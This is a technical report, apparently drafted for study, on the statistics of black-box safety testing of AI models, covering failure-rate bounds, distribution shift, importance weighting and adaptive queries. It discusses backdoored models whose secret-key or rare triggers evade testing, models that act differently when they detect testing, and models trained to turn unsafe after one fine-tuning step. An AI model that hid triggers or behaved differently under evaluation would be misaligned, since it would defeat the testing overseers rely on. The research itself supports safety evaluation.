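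After developers repair a fault, a black-box tester has to start a new record of failure-free tests, because the old tests were of a different program, unless the failure rates of successive repaired versions follow a trend the tester can rely on. Butler and Finelli examined statistical models that extrapolate from these rates. For one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target for a flight control system, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug is rarer than the one before and takes longer to find.

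Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warned in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that reliability requirements for critical software often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that requirements of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour had prompted the work. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

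Ray and Thakkar calculate that sampling alone takes about three billion runs to bound a failure probability at 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence, which is the rule of three again. This assumes that no run fails and that the tester knows the input distribution exactly. They can reduce the number of runs by examining the program's code. If a proof covers all inputs except a region with probability 0.001, and the tester samples only within that region, three million runs are enough. A black-box tester can't do this because the proof depends on the program's internal structure.

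Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In the United States, about 1.09 people died in road accidents for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive ln(20)/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need around 12.5 years.

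### What a clean record says about future use

A tester can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a model will fail in its next million queries, which an upper limit on the failure rate doesn't directly give. The rule combines the test results with a prior, the probabilities assigned to possible failure rates before any tests.

Suppose the tester starts with a uniform prior, in which every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability that the next m queries are also free of failures is

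(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 3,000 clean tests, the chance of another 3,000 without a failure is about 50%. The chance of a million more without a failure is 0.3%. On this view, a long clean record supports predictions over a period of roughly the same length, but gives very little support for predictions over a much longer one.

The uniform prior is a poor description of what most testers believe, though. It gives a 99% probability to failure rates above 1% and a probability of zero to a model that never fails. Consider instead a tester who thinks there is a 90% chance that the model has no trigger and a 10% chance that it has one with ε = 0.001. After 3,000 clean tests, the probability of the trigger is

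(0.1 × 0.0497)/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.0497) ≈ 0.55%

The probability of at least one failure in the next million queries is then also about 0.55%, while the uniform prior gives 99.7% from the same record.

Almost all of the difference comes from the prior, so anyone who relies on the lower figure needs evidence for it from outside the test. The second tester also left out smaller trigger rates. A trigger with a rate of one in a million would go undetected in 3,000 tests 99.7% of the time, so passing them would hardly change the probability that such a trigger exists. It would have a 63% chance of causing a failure within a million queries.

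*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors that seem neutral can give conflicting results when no event has occurred. After 3,000 clean tests, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.0010 on the failure rate. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 0.00064 because it puts more weight on rates close to 0 and 1. The paper recommends using a prior that represents the available information and keeping the whole resulting distribution, because cautious upper limits can backfire in further calculations.

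*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule of three becomes too pessimistic when someone combines several limits. Suppose a system fails if any of its ten parts fails, and each part has separately passed 3,000 tests. The rule of three gives each part an upper limit of 0.001, and the ten limits add up to 0.01. With a uniform prior for each part's failure rate, however, the 95% upper limit on the sum of the ten rates is about 0.0052.

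### Measuring the rate

A tester who runs n tests on a model with failure rate ε will see nε failures on average, with a standard deviation of √(nε(1 − ε)). As a fraction of the average, the standard deviation is √((1 − ε)/(nε)). For the estimate to be within a fraction r of the true rate about 95% of the time, 1.96 standard deviations must be no more than r, so

n ≈ (1.96/r)² × (1 − ε)/ε

Estimating a failure rate ε to within a relative error r takes on the order of 1/(εr²) tests. For ε = 0.001 and r = 10%, a tester needs about 384,000 tests at 95% confidence, 128 times as many as for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

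Estimating the failure rate ε to within 10% of its true value takes about 384 failures, whatever the rate, and each failure takes an average of 1/ε tests.

| Relative error (r) | Failures needed | Tests when ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 15 | 15,000 |
| 20% | about 96 | 96,000 |
| 10% | about 384 | 384,000 |
| 1% | about 38,400 | 38 million |

The top row is only a rough guide, because the formula's normal approximation is less accurate for so few failures. In the driving example, Kalra and Paddock found that measuring the fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, 32 times the distance needed for the failure-free demonstration.

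Many safety decisions don't need a measurement this precise. Suppose the requirement is a rate below 0.001. If a model's true rate is 0.0001, the 6,294-test plan correctly passes it 97% of the time. But if the true rate is 0.0009, it takes about a million runs to keep the chances of wrongly passing and wrongly failing a model at 5% each.

Ray and Thakkar ran into this difficulty with a program that classifies computing loads. They compared the probability of an event, 0.00668, with various thresholds. When the threshold was within 0.0005 of that probability, 200,000 plain random samples were not enough to decide which was larger. Their own method, which also analyses the code, needed about 520 samples.

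### Stopping after enough failures

To plan a measurement with the formula above, the tester needs to know ε, which is what they are trying to estimate. They can avoid this by testing until they have seen a set number of failures, instead of fixing the number of tests in advance.

Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross give a rule of this kind in *An Optimal Algorithm for Monte Carlo Estimation* (2000). It works for any independent losses between 0 and 1, as follows:

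1. Choose a relative error r and a permitted probability η of missing it, and calculate Y = 1 + (1 + r) × 4(e − 2)ln(2/η)/r².
2. Run random tests, adding up the losses, until the total reaches Y.
3. Divide Y by the number of tests and report the result.

The reported figure is within a fraction r of the true average loss with probability at least 1 − η. For r = 10% and η = 5%, Y is about 1,167. If each failure has a loss of 1, the tester stops at the 1,167th failure. When ε = 0.001, this takes about 1.17 million tests on average, about three times the 384,000 from the earlier formula. With the extra tests, the guarantee holds without relying on the normal approximation or on knowing the rate.

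The number of tests adjusts automatically to the failure rate. If ε were 0.0001, the same tester would run about 11.7 million tests. If the model never failed, the tester would never stop, so the procedure needs a cap. A tester who reaches a cap of 100,000 tests without seeing a failure can't measure the rate, but can report an upper limit of 0.00003.

### Why measuring costs more than seeing

The formula 1/(εr²) gives the number of tests that is enough if we estimate the failure rate with the ordinary average of the test results. We can show that no other estimator would need far fewer tests by using another two-point argument, this time with two models that both sometimes fail.

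Suppose two models have failure rates of 0.00100 and 0.00123. No single estimate is within 10% of both rates, because 10% above the first is 0.00110 and 10% below the second is 0.00111. An estimator that is within 10% of the true rate with probability 95% would therefore identify which model was tested 95% of the time. This requires a total variation distance of at least 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 between the two models' test records.

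For one test, the distance is the difference between the rates, 0.00023. Adding these up shows that the distance after m tests is at most 0.00023m, so the tester needs at least 0.9/0.00023, or about 3,900 tests. This bound is correct but far below 384,000. In general, the argument gives a lower bound on the order of 1/(rε).

It is so low because adding up the distances counts every test as evidence in the same direction, when either model may by chance fail more or less often than its average. After m tests, the expected numbers of failures differ by about mrε, while chance variation in each is about √(mε). The difference exceeds the chance variation only when m is larger than 1/(εr²).

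The Kullback-Leibler divergence captures this effect. For two distributions P and Q, it is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Averaging the logarithm lets evidence for one model cancel evidence for the other. The divergence for m independent tests is exactly m times the divergence for one. Pinsker's inequality then converts the total back into a limit on total variation distance:

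total variation distance ≤ √(m × KL/2)

For failure rates of ε and (1 + r)ε, with both ε and r small, the divergence for one test is about εr²/2. The distance after m tests is therefore at most about (r/2)√(mε), which stays small until m is on the order of 1/(εr²).

For the rates 0.00100 and 0.00123, the divergence is 0.000023 per test. To reach a distance of 0.9, the tester needs at least 2 × 0.81/0.000023, or about 70,000 tests. This is still only about a fifth of the 384,000 that the ordinary average needs, but it changes with ε and r in the same way. Halving the permitted error multiplies both numbers by about four but only doubles the bound from adding up distances.

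The cancellation doesn't occur when the alternative is a safe model with a failure rate of zero, as in the two-point lower bound for random inputs. A single failure then proves that the model is unsafe, whatever later tests show, which is why the divergence from the unsafe model to the safe one is infinite. Seeing a failure therefore takes on the order of 1/ε tests, with no factor of 1/r².

### Small errors and large numbers of queries

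The measurement results so far concern relative error. If the tester only needs a small absolute error, rare failures make the task easier. For example, when the true failure rate ε is 0.001, reporting a rate of 0 without running any tests is off by 0.001.

For an absolute error of a, the tester needs about (1.96/a)² × ε(1 − ε) tests, as long as that number is large enough for the normal approximation to hold. With a = 0.0001, this is 96 million tests for a model that fails half the time but 384,000 for a model that fails once in a thousand. Ray and Thakkar give a formula for absolute error in which the number of tests grows as the event becomes rarer, but that formula is correct for relative error.

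The two-point bound leads to the same conclusion. When δ = ε, the minimax error for the pair in the running example is at most εL/2, or 0.00045, before the first test. A tester who judges accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 might consider that good enough.

An error of 0.00045 in the failure rate may be too large for a developer who expects a very large number of queries. For a service that answers a billion queries a day, it is an error of 450,000 failures a day. The table shows what lower failure rates would mean for such a service and how many tests it would take to detect or measure them.

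| Failure rate | Expected failures per day | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing one | Tests to measure the rate within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000,000 | about 3,000 | 384,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 3 million | 384 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 3 billion | 384 billion |

A thousand rude answers a day, out of a billion, would be a minor problem, but a thousand sets of working instructions for a weapon would be a serious one. The worse a single failure is, the lower the failure rate the developer has to rule out, and ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests.

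Each output must also be scored, and Butler and Finelli remark that checking a program's answer often takes much longer than running the program. At one second per output, scoring three billion outputs takes 95 years, or about five weeks with a thousand scorers working in parallel around the clock. An automatic scorer makes this feasible but introduces errors. If it wrongly marks one safe answer in 100,000 as harmful, three billion tests of a perfectly safe model produce about 30,000 false alarms, and someone has to check them before the developer can say that the tests found no failures.

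## When test inputs and deployment inputs differ

If deployment inputs differ from test inputs, a tester cannot estimate the deployment trigger rate δ from test results alone, however many tests they run. To estimate deployment risk, they also need a bound on how much the two kinds of input differ, or a sample of deployment inputs.

A sample of deployment inputs gives a much better estimate of deployment risk than the same number of tests. With 738 scored deployment inputs, the average loss is within 0.05 of the deployment risk with 95% confidence. In the running example, a tester who reweights test results needs about 50,000 tests to reach the same accuracy, and must know exactly how much more or less common each input is in deployment than in testing.

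### One test record, two groups of users

Suppose a developer tests the model from the running example on a million random prompts and then sells it to two customers. The first customer's users write prompts much like the test prompts, so δ₁ = 0.001. The second customer's users often type abuse, which triggers the failure, so δ₂ = 0.2. The deployment risk is 0.0009 for the first customer and 0.18 for the second.

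The test record has the same distribution in both cases, because it depends only on the model and the test prompts. By the two-point argument, therefore, for every number of tests m,

worst-case expected error ≥ |δ₁ − δ₂|L/2

In this example the error is at least 0.0896. A million tests contain about a thousand triggers, so the developer can estimate ε and L accurately but can't use those estimates to tell the customers apart. If δ could be anything from 0 to 1, the error would be at least L/2, or 0.45.

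This is consistent with the earlier lower bound of (δL/2)(1 − ε)^m, which approaches zero as m grows, because that bound concerns a safe model and an unsafe model with a known δ. Once a trigger reveals the unsafe model, the tester reports a risk of 0.18, a figure they had before testing. If they instead know only that δ is either 0.001 or 0.2, unlimited testing reduces the worst-case error only from 0.0900 to 0.0896.

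Srivastava assumes that a black-box tester has no deployment data and defines δ only as a minimum for the deployment trigger rate. If the true rate can be anywhere from 0.2 to 1, the error is at least 0.8 × 0.9/2 = 0.36 for any m. The theorem's lower bound still holds, but no estimator can match it.

Srivastava's remark that the plain average's error shrinks exponentially is wrong, and using a different function of the test results would not fix it, because no function can make up for the missing information about δ. The remark is wrong even when δ = ε. After 10,000 tests in that case, the claimed rate would give an error of about 0.00000004, but the average's standard error is about 0.0003 because it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. The preprint also contradicts the remark elsewhere by listing matching upper bounds as an open question.

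### Models that behave differently outside the tests

Even with the same users, two models can behave identically in every test and differently afterwards. A theorem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states that if two accounts of a model's behaviour agree on every interaction a test can produce but disagree elsewhere, no such test can establish which account is true.

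The theorem assumes that such a pair exists, which makes the proof short. The result therefore doesn't show how common these pairs are among trained models, and Santos-Grueiro describes it as conditional, not as a universal impossibility. The assumption is plausible for a flexible model that can detect cues about whether it is being tested.

Santos-Grueiro also gives an upper bound on how much a model's behaviour can change between testing and deployment. The total variation distance between the model's outputs in the two settings is at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information, in natural-log units, between what the model observes and which setting it is in, with the two settings equally likely. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another.

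If triggers in the running example are the only inputs whose frequency changes, I is about 0.072, so the distance is at most 0.38. The change in trigger frequency can actually produce a distance of at most 0.199, so the 0.38 limit is correct but loose. The tester also has to know how deployment inputs differ from test inputs to calculate I.

### Limiting how much deployment can differ

One way to restore an estimate is to assume a density ratio bound, W. Under this assumption, no set of inputs is more than W times as common in deployment as in testing. The trigger set is one such set, so

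δ ≤ Wε

Losses can't be negative, so the deployment risk is at most W times the test risk. In the running example, triggers are 200 times as common in deployment, and 200 × 0.0009 gives the correct deployment risk of 0.18.

By the rule of three, 3,000 clean tests give a 95% upper limit of about 0.001 on ε, if every trigger input produces a failure that the tester recognises. The limit on δ is then 1% if W = 10 and 100% if W = 1,000, so in the second case the tests provide no information about deployment.

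Another option is to assume that the total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions is at most τ. The probability of any set of inputs then differs by at most τ between the two, so δ ≤ ε + τ. The table shows the 95% upper limit on δ under each assumption after a series of tests with no failures.

| Clean tests | W = 10 | W = 1,000 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1% | 100% | 1.1% |
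| 30,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 1.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 1.001% |

More tests always lower the limit under a density ratio bound, but with τ = 0.01 the limit never falls below 1%, because one deployment input in a hundred could be of a kind that never appears in testing. For a service with a billion queries a day, 1% is ten million queries.

The tester has to justify W or τ with evidence from outside the test record. For example, if 2% of test prompts are in Portuguese and at most 30% of user prompts will be, a W of 15 accounts for the change in language, but it accounts for the whole change only if the Portuguese test prompts are typical of what Portuguese-speaking users write. If no test prompts are in Portuguese but some user prompts are, W is infinite.

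For long texts, W can be enormous even when the two sources look similar. If each token of a 1,000-token prompt is 1% more likely in deployment than in testing, the whole prompt is about 21,000 times as likely. The tester only needs a ratio for the inputs on which the model fails, but since they don't know which inputs those are, they have to argue that no plausible set of failures is more than W times as likely in deployment as in testing.

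A related bound comes from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one source of data and used on another. As Srivastava describes it, *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010) shows that the risk on the new source is at most the risk on the old source plus an H-divergence. An H-divergence counts only the differences between sources that some classifier in a chosen class can detect.

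This can make the distance smaller and easier to measure than total variation. But if no classifier in the class can recognise triggers, the measured distance may be near zero even though δ is 200 times ε, so a valid bound also has to allow for failures that the class can't represent. Measuring the distance requires a sample of deployment inputs, but the tester doesn't have to score the model's answers to them.

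### Reweighting the test results

A tester who knows how much more common each input is in deployment can correct for the difference. Let w(x) be the probability of input x in deployment divided by its probability in testing. Importance weighting multiplies each observed loss by this ratio and averages the results:

estimated risk = (1/m) Σ w(xᵢ)ℓᵢ

Inputs that are rarer in the tests than in deployment get more weight, so the estimate is correct on average, but it can still be far off in a single series of tests. In the running example, each trigger has a weight of 200. About 90% of testers who run 100 tests will see no trigger and estimate a risk of 0. A tester who sees one trigger will estimate a risk of 200 × 0.9/100 = 1.8, which is higher than the largest possible loss.

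The variance of the estimate shows how many tests are enough. For a single test in the running example it is

0.001 × (200 × 0.9)² − 0.18² ≈ 32.4

The tester needs about 384,000 tests to measure the deployment risk to within 10% at 95% confidence. Measuring ε to within 10% takes the same number, because the weighted estimate is the observed frequency of triggers multiplied by 180. About 1,540 tests would be enough if the inputs were sampled directly from deployment.

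The tester can't safely use the observed variance to decide when to stop. If the first 100 tests contain no trigger, every weighted loss is 0, so the observed variance is also 0. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) warn in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that this way of checking convergence is inherently unreliable.

"The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling" shows that roughly e^D samples are needed when the logarithm of the weight varies little across deployment inputs, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the deployment distribution to the test distribution. The running example doesn't meet that condition if only the frequency of triggers changes. D is then 0.88 and e^D is only 2.4, but it takes 1,000 tests on average to see the first trigger.

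The figure is misleading because the logarithm of the weight is 5.3 for triggers and −0.22 for everything else, so its average, 0.88, is far from both values. The full theorem includes a term for this variation, and its error guarantee is useless in this example with fewer than about 16,500 tests.

Chatterjee and Diaconis give a separate theorem for rare events, which suits a trigger set better. It replaces the deployment distribution in D with the distribution of deployment inputs that are triggers. If users send the same mix of triggers as the tests contain, e^D is 1/ε, or 1,000. If the tests contain ten equally common kinds of trigger and users send only one of them, e^D is 10,000.

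Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) make this requirement more precise in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. They study when the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one approaches 1 across a sequence of problems in which the event may become ever rarer. In this report's notation, the ratio can approach 1 only if the expected trigger exposure mε grows without limit. If mε settles at 1, the estimate is 0 about 37% of the time, even though every weight is exactly right.

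Importance weighting usually makes rare events easier to study because researchers choose a sampling distribution in which the event is more common. For the passive evaluator, the event is rarer in the test inputs than in deployment. Beh and colleagues prove that when the event is far rarer in the sampling distribution than in the target, some sample sizes are large enough for sampling directly from the target but too small for importance weighting. Their proof uses a sample size of 1/√(εδ), which is about 71 for the running example. On average, 71 deployment inputs contain about 14 triggers, while 71 test inputs have only a 7% chance of containing any.

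### Testing for several kinds of deployment

A different measure, the χ²-divergence, accounts for the large weights that the average logarithm understates. For two distributions P and Q,

χ²(P, Q) = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that this divergence determines the order of the sample size that is necessary and sufficient for importance weighting with bounded losses. The divergence also determines the effective sample size, m/(1 + χ²), which is roughly the number of direct samples that would be as informative. In the running example, 1 + χ² is 40.6, so by this measure 1,000 tests are about as informative as 25 deployment inputs.

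Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, use the χ²-divergence to study a model that will serve several groups of users. They call each group's input distribution an environment, and want to estimate the model's risk in all k environments to within an absolute error a. They assume that the tester knows all k distributions, so the difficulty over δ does not arise.

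If the environments don't overlap at all, the number of tests has to grow in proportion to k/a², so the tester can do little better than test each environment separately. If they overlap, one set of tests can serve them all. The χ²-radius, V, measures how far apart the environments are. For any test distribution, consider the largest χ²-divergence of an environment from it. V is the smallest value this can take over all test distributions.

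In Wu and colleagues' procedure, the tester draws inputs from the best test distribution and weights the losses for each environment. They divide the weighted losses into blocks, average each block and report the median of the averages, so that a few very large weights can't dominate the result. To succeed in every environment with probability at least 1 − η, the procedure needs on the order of

(1 + V) ln(k/η)/a²

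tests.

The developer could reasonably draw half the test inputs from each of the two customers' distributions. Triggers then make up about 10% of the tests, and χ² is 0.11 for both customers. The penalty 1 + χ² is therefore 1.11, compared with 40.6 for tests that match only the first customer. This is only possible if the developer can obtain inputs that resemble the second customer's.

Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order V/a², but it applies only if no input is too over-represented in deployment relative to testing. They show why some such condition is necessary. Suppose deployment differs from testing only on a set of inputs with probability 0.001 in deployment and 10⁻⁹ in testing. Then χ² is about 1,000, but a tester who ignored the set would get an estimate that is off by at most 0.001.

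The bounds depend on V and a in the same way, but their constants are far apart. One block in the procedure contains over 2,000 times as many tests as the lower bound requires. The factor ln k is unavoidable, however. Wu and colleagues construct families of k environments in which V is at most 1 but the number of tests must still grow in proportion to ln k.

The same method extends to infinitely many environments if every environment has a neighbour on a finite list within a total variation distance of a/2. For each environment, the tester reports the estimated risk of that neighbour.

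### When one failure matters

An estimate of average risk isn't enough if a model must never fail, or may fail on at most a few inputs. Wu and colleagues prove an impossibility result for counting how many of the 2^n possible inputs make a model fail, where the model takes n bits as input.

Suppose the model either never fails or fails on a randomly placed run of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs. If the number of tests times 2M + 1 is at most a quarter of 2^n, the tests all miss the run with probability at least 3/4. When that happens, the tester can't distinguish the two cases, and any count they report is off by more than M in at least one. So no procedure with so few tests can guarantee a count within M with probability 2/3.

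With 40-bit inputs and M = 1,000, this rules out any procedure that uses up to about 137 million tests. About two in a billion inputs are in the failure set, so the expected trigger exposure over that many tests is at most a quarter. This is the usual rare-trigger barrier, applied to the number of failures instead of the average loss.

The result holds even if the tester knows that the model is simple. A small circuit is enough to make a model fail on a run of consecutive inputs, because it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers. Other restrictions do help, and Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests detect a wrong one with probability 99.9%. A tester could rely on this reasoning only with evidence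 that any failures the model has must be widespread.

### After the model is updated

Developers often retrain a model after testing it, so the deployed model may differ from the tested one. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that even unlimited black-box testing can't guarantee that a model will behave safely after a single further training step.

For example, a model with two weights might multiply its input by the first weight and then by the second. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same outputs as weights of 10 and 0.1, so no black-box test can distinguish them. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the other. For a small step, the change in output is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for the first model and about 100 for the second. The same training step therefore changes the second model's outputs about 50 times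 as much.

Bakman and colleagues extended this to large networks, choosing the weights so that one training step on harmless data produces a particular forbidden output. They also trained language models to behave this way. One such version of Llama-3.2-3B gave safe answers to 95.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, but only 8.5% after one training step on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples. The original model's rate went from 97.5% to 97.3%.

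The effect depended on the training data. When the step used mathematics problems instead, the altered model still gave safe answers to 92.3% of the requests. Bakman and colleagues trained these models to fail after an update, and don't claim that ordinary training has this effect. A tester can handle a particular update by retesting the model afterwards, as Butler and Finelli started a new record after each repair.

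### What deployment samples are worth

The most direct way to find the deployment risk is to score the model on deployment inputs. Developers can do this without exposing users to the new model by running it on prompts that users sent to an earlier version.

For n independent deployment inputs with losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average loss is off by more than a to 2e^(−2na²). To keep this probability below η, it is enough to have

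n ≥ ln(2/η)/(2a²)

With a = 0.05 and η = 0.05, n is 738. The tester doesn't need to know ε, L, W or which inputs are triggers. In the running example, 14 deployment inputs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, compared with 2,995 test inputs for the same chance.

Sampling test prompts from deployment doesn't make failures easy to find if those failures are rare in deployment. Past prompts may also differ from future ones. If the distributions of past and future prompts are within a total variation distance of τ, the estimated failure rate can be off by up to τ in addition to the sampling error.

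Srivastava proposes a white-box alternative, in which the tester also inspects the model's internal computations. A probe, a tool that reads these computations, labels each input as a trigger or a non-trigger. Its specificity, α₀, is the probability that it labels a non-trigger correctly, and its sensitivity, α₁, is the same probability for a trigger. Srivastava defines the probe's quality as γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, so that a perfect probe has γ = 1 and random guessing gives γ = 0. The theorem states that an error of at most a, with probability at least 1 − η, takes

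18 ln(12/η)/(γ²a²)

deployment inputs and as many test inputs. For γ = 0.8 and a = η = 0.05, this is about 61,700 of each. Plain averaging needs 738 deployment inputs for the same guarantee, no test inputs and no access to the model's internals. What gets the white-box tester past the black-box limit is the deployment data, which a black-box tester could use too.

The theorem's estimator is also wrong. It corrects the average loss on inputs labelled as triggers with the formula

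corrected ℓ₁ = (α₀ℓ̂₁ − (1 − α₀)ℓ̂₀)/γ

where ℓ̂₁ and ℓ̂₀ are the average losses on inputs the probe labels as triggers and non-triggers. Suppose the probe has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.5. It finds only half of the triggers, but every input it labels as a trigger is one, so ℓ̂₁ is already correct at 0.9. The formula divides this by γ = 0.5 and gives 1.8. The matching formula for non-triggers gives about −0.9 instead of 0. Together they produce an estimated deployment risk of about −0.36, when the true risk is 0.18, and more samples don't help.

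The mistake is in the proof that the correction is unbiased. It multiplies each group's average loss by the group's share of the inputs, but the estimator contains no such factors. The proof then drops a factor of p, the trigger rate among the inputs used for the averages. If A is the share of inputs that the probe labels as triggers, the correct formula is

ℓ₁ = (α₀Aℓ̂₁ − (1 − α₀)(1 − A)ℓ̂₀)/(γp)

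In the example, A is half of p, and the formula gives the correct value, 0.9. If the tester takes all these averages from scored deployment inputs, the corrected estimate of deployment risk simplifies to Aℓ̂₁ + (1 − A)ℓ̂₀. This is the plain average loss, so the probe doesn't improve the estimate.

Another problem is that the theorem's sample size doesn't depend on ε, although the number of tests needed to estimate the loss on triggers does. The proof treats each group's average as if it came from all the test inputs, but only inputs with that label contribute. If ε is 10⁻⁶, 61,700 test inputs have a 94% chance of containing no trigger, in which case even a perfect probe would give the tester no losses from which to estimate ℓ₁.

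A probe can still be useful when deployment inputs are available but scoring the answers is expensive. With γ = 0.8, a tester can estimate δ to within 0.05 at 95% confidence from about 1,150 unscored deployment inputs. The tester must know the probe's specificity and sensitivity accurately, and must already have a collection of known triggers to measure the sensitivity.

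## Whether choosing the queries helps

Choosing the queries helps when a model's failures follow a pattern, because the answer to one query is then evidence about others. If the triggers have no pattern, choosing queries adaptively is no more likely to hit one than drawing inputs at random. Users may still hit triggers often if their inputs contain something that the tester's inputs don't.

### Triggers without a pattern

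Srivastava studies adaptive evaluators by scattering the triggers at random. A hash function assigns every input a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and the unsafe model fails on inputs whose number is below ε, which is 0.001 in the running example. The evaluator knows this design but not which hash function the model uses.

Each new query then has a probability ε of hitting a trigger, however the tester chose it. Until the first hit, the tester sees only answers that the safe model would also give, and these contain no information about the hash function. The probabilities for m queries add up to mε, so the chance of at least one hit is at most mε. In Theorem 5.1, Srivastava concludes that for any adaptive evaluator,

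worst-case expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε)

The proof takes the hash function from an m-wise independent family. The hash values of any m different inputs then behave like m separate random draws, so knowing m − 1 of them reveals nothing about the last. A random polynomial with m coefficients has this property, so the model can store a trigger rule that withstands 1,000 queries as 1,000 coefficients, however many inputs are possible.

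The proof also relies on Yao's principle. Suppose the model the tester faces is drawn at random from some distribution. The tester's worst-case error over all the models is at least their average error under that distribution, because a maximum is never below an average. So a proof that every strategy has a large worst-case error only needs one distribution under which every strategy has a large average error. Srivastava's distribution picks the safe model half the time and otherwise an unsafe model with a random hash function.

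With this hash function, the formula for random tests, (1 − ε)^m, also applies to adaptive evaluators, although Srivastava says it doesn't. The queries a tester would send before any hit don't depend on the hash function, so m different queries all miss with probability exactly (1 − ε)^m.

### A condition the theorem needs

Theorem 5.1 fails if users send only a few different inputs. If everyone who uses a museum's app asks the model the same question, a tester who sends that question once knows the deployment risk, yet the formula still gives a positive error. The proof assumes that the average gap between the two models' risks is still εL after a series of misses, but in this example a single miss reduces that gap to zero.

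The theorem requires deployment inputs to be varied. Let κ be the largest share of deployment inputs that any m different inputs account for. Suppose none of the m inputs that the tester would send to the safe model is a trigger. Then the unsafe model returns the same answers to them, and the tester reports the same estimate for both models. The two errors therefore add up to at least the gap between the models' risks.

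Now consider a deployment input that is not on the list. It is a trigger with probability ε, and it and any one listed input are both triggers with probability ε². The probability that it is a trigger while nothing on the list is one is therefore at least ε − mε². These inputs make up at least 1 − κ of deployment, so the two errors sum to at least εL(1 − mε)(1 − κ) on average. The larger is at least half the sum:

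worst-case expected error ≥ (εL/2)(1 − mε)(1 − κ)

This is at least as large as Srivastava's bound whenever κ is at most 1/2. The argument compares inputs only two at a time, so pairwise independence is enough, although Srivastava describes m-wise independence as necessary.

It also covers models whose outputs on triggers partly overlap, because it only uses series with no hit. Srivastava's Proposition 9.1 multiplies the adaptive bound by the distance c between those outputs, while its proof multiplies by 1 − c. Neither factor belongs there, and the one in the proof would reduce the bound to zero at c = 1, the case Theorem 5.1 covers.

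### How small the guaranteed error is

In the running example, Srivastava's bound is 0.000225 before the first query, 0.000197 after 125 queries and zero after 1,000. A tester who reports 0.00045 without sending any queries is off by only about 0.00045, as in the earlier case of equal trigger rates. Here this holds for the safe model and, if deployment inputs are varied, for almost every unsafe one.

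For comparison, Srivastava's bound for random tests is 0.040 after 125 tests, about 200 times as large. But that bound allows users to hit triggers 200 times as often as the tester does, whereas in Theorem 5.1 users on average hit them exactly as often as the tester. The difference between the bounds therefore doesn't mean that choosing queries makes the task 200 times easier.

Srivastava leaves open whether any adaptive method gets the error far below εL once m is much larger than 1/ε. When deployment inputs are varied, the earlier rule for testers who can't recognise triggers gets the error that low, with ε in place of δ. Its error is about 0.000006 after 5,000 queries.

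### A secret key is enough

Srivastava proves that the deployment trigger rate, averaged over hash functions, is ε for any deployment distribution. He concludes that a deployment rate far above ε depends on problems too hard for the tester's computer to solve. But the proof assumes that the deployment distribution doesn't depend on the hash function. If users' inputs depend on the same secret as the triggers, the deployment rate can differ enormously from ε without any assumption about computational hardness.

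Suppose that the unsafe model fails only on prompts that begin with a secret key of n random bits, and that every user's prompt begins with this key. Then δ is 1. Each query tests one possible key, so m chosen queries find the right one with probability at most m/2^n. More computing power doesn't help, because the answers contain no information about the key until a query hits it. If users include the key in a fraction δ of their prompts, the two-point argument gives

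worst-case expected error ≥ (δL/2)(1 − m/2^n)

A key of eight random characters from an alphabet of 32 has 40 bits. A million queries would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. With δ = 1 and L = 0.9, the error stays at about 0.45.

The trigger in the running example could be a three-digit code. It is one of a thousand possible codes, so ε is 0.001, and 20% of users' prompts begin with it, so δ is 0.2. A tester who knows that the failure depends on a code can try a different one each time, whereas random tests repeat some codes.

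| Queries | Chance of a hit with random codes | Chance of a hit with a new code each time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 50% |
| 950 | 61.3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 100% |

Choosing the queries cuts the number needed for a 95% chance of a hit from 2,995 to 950, but the number is still proportional to 1/ε. After 500 queries, the worst-case error is at least 0.045, a quarter of the full deployment risk.

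Such a key could also arise by accident. A company might start every prompt with the same confidential instructions, and something in those instructions might make the model fail. Similar instructions would probably cause the same failure, so the tester would not have to guess the exact wording. The company can remove the difficulty by giving the tester the instructions or a single real prompt.

### What cryptography adds

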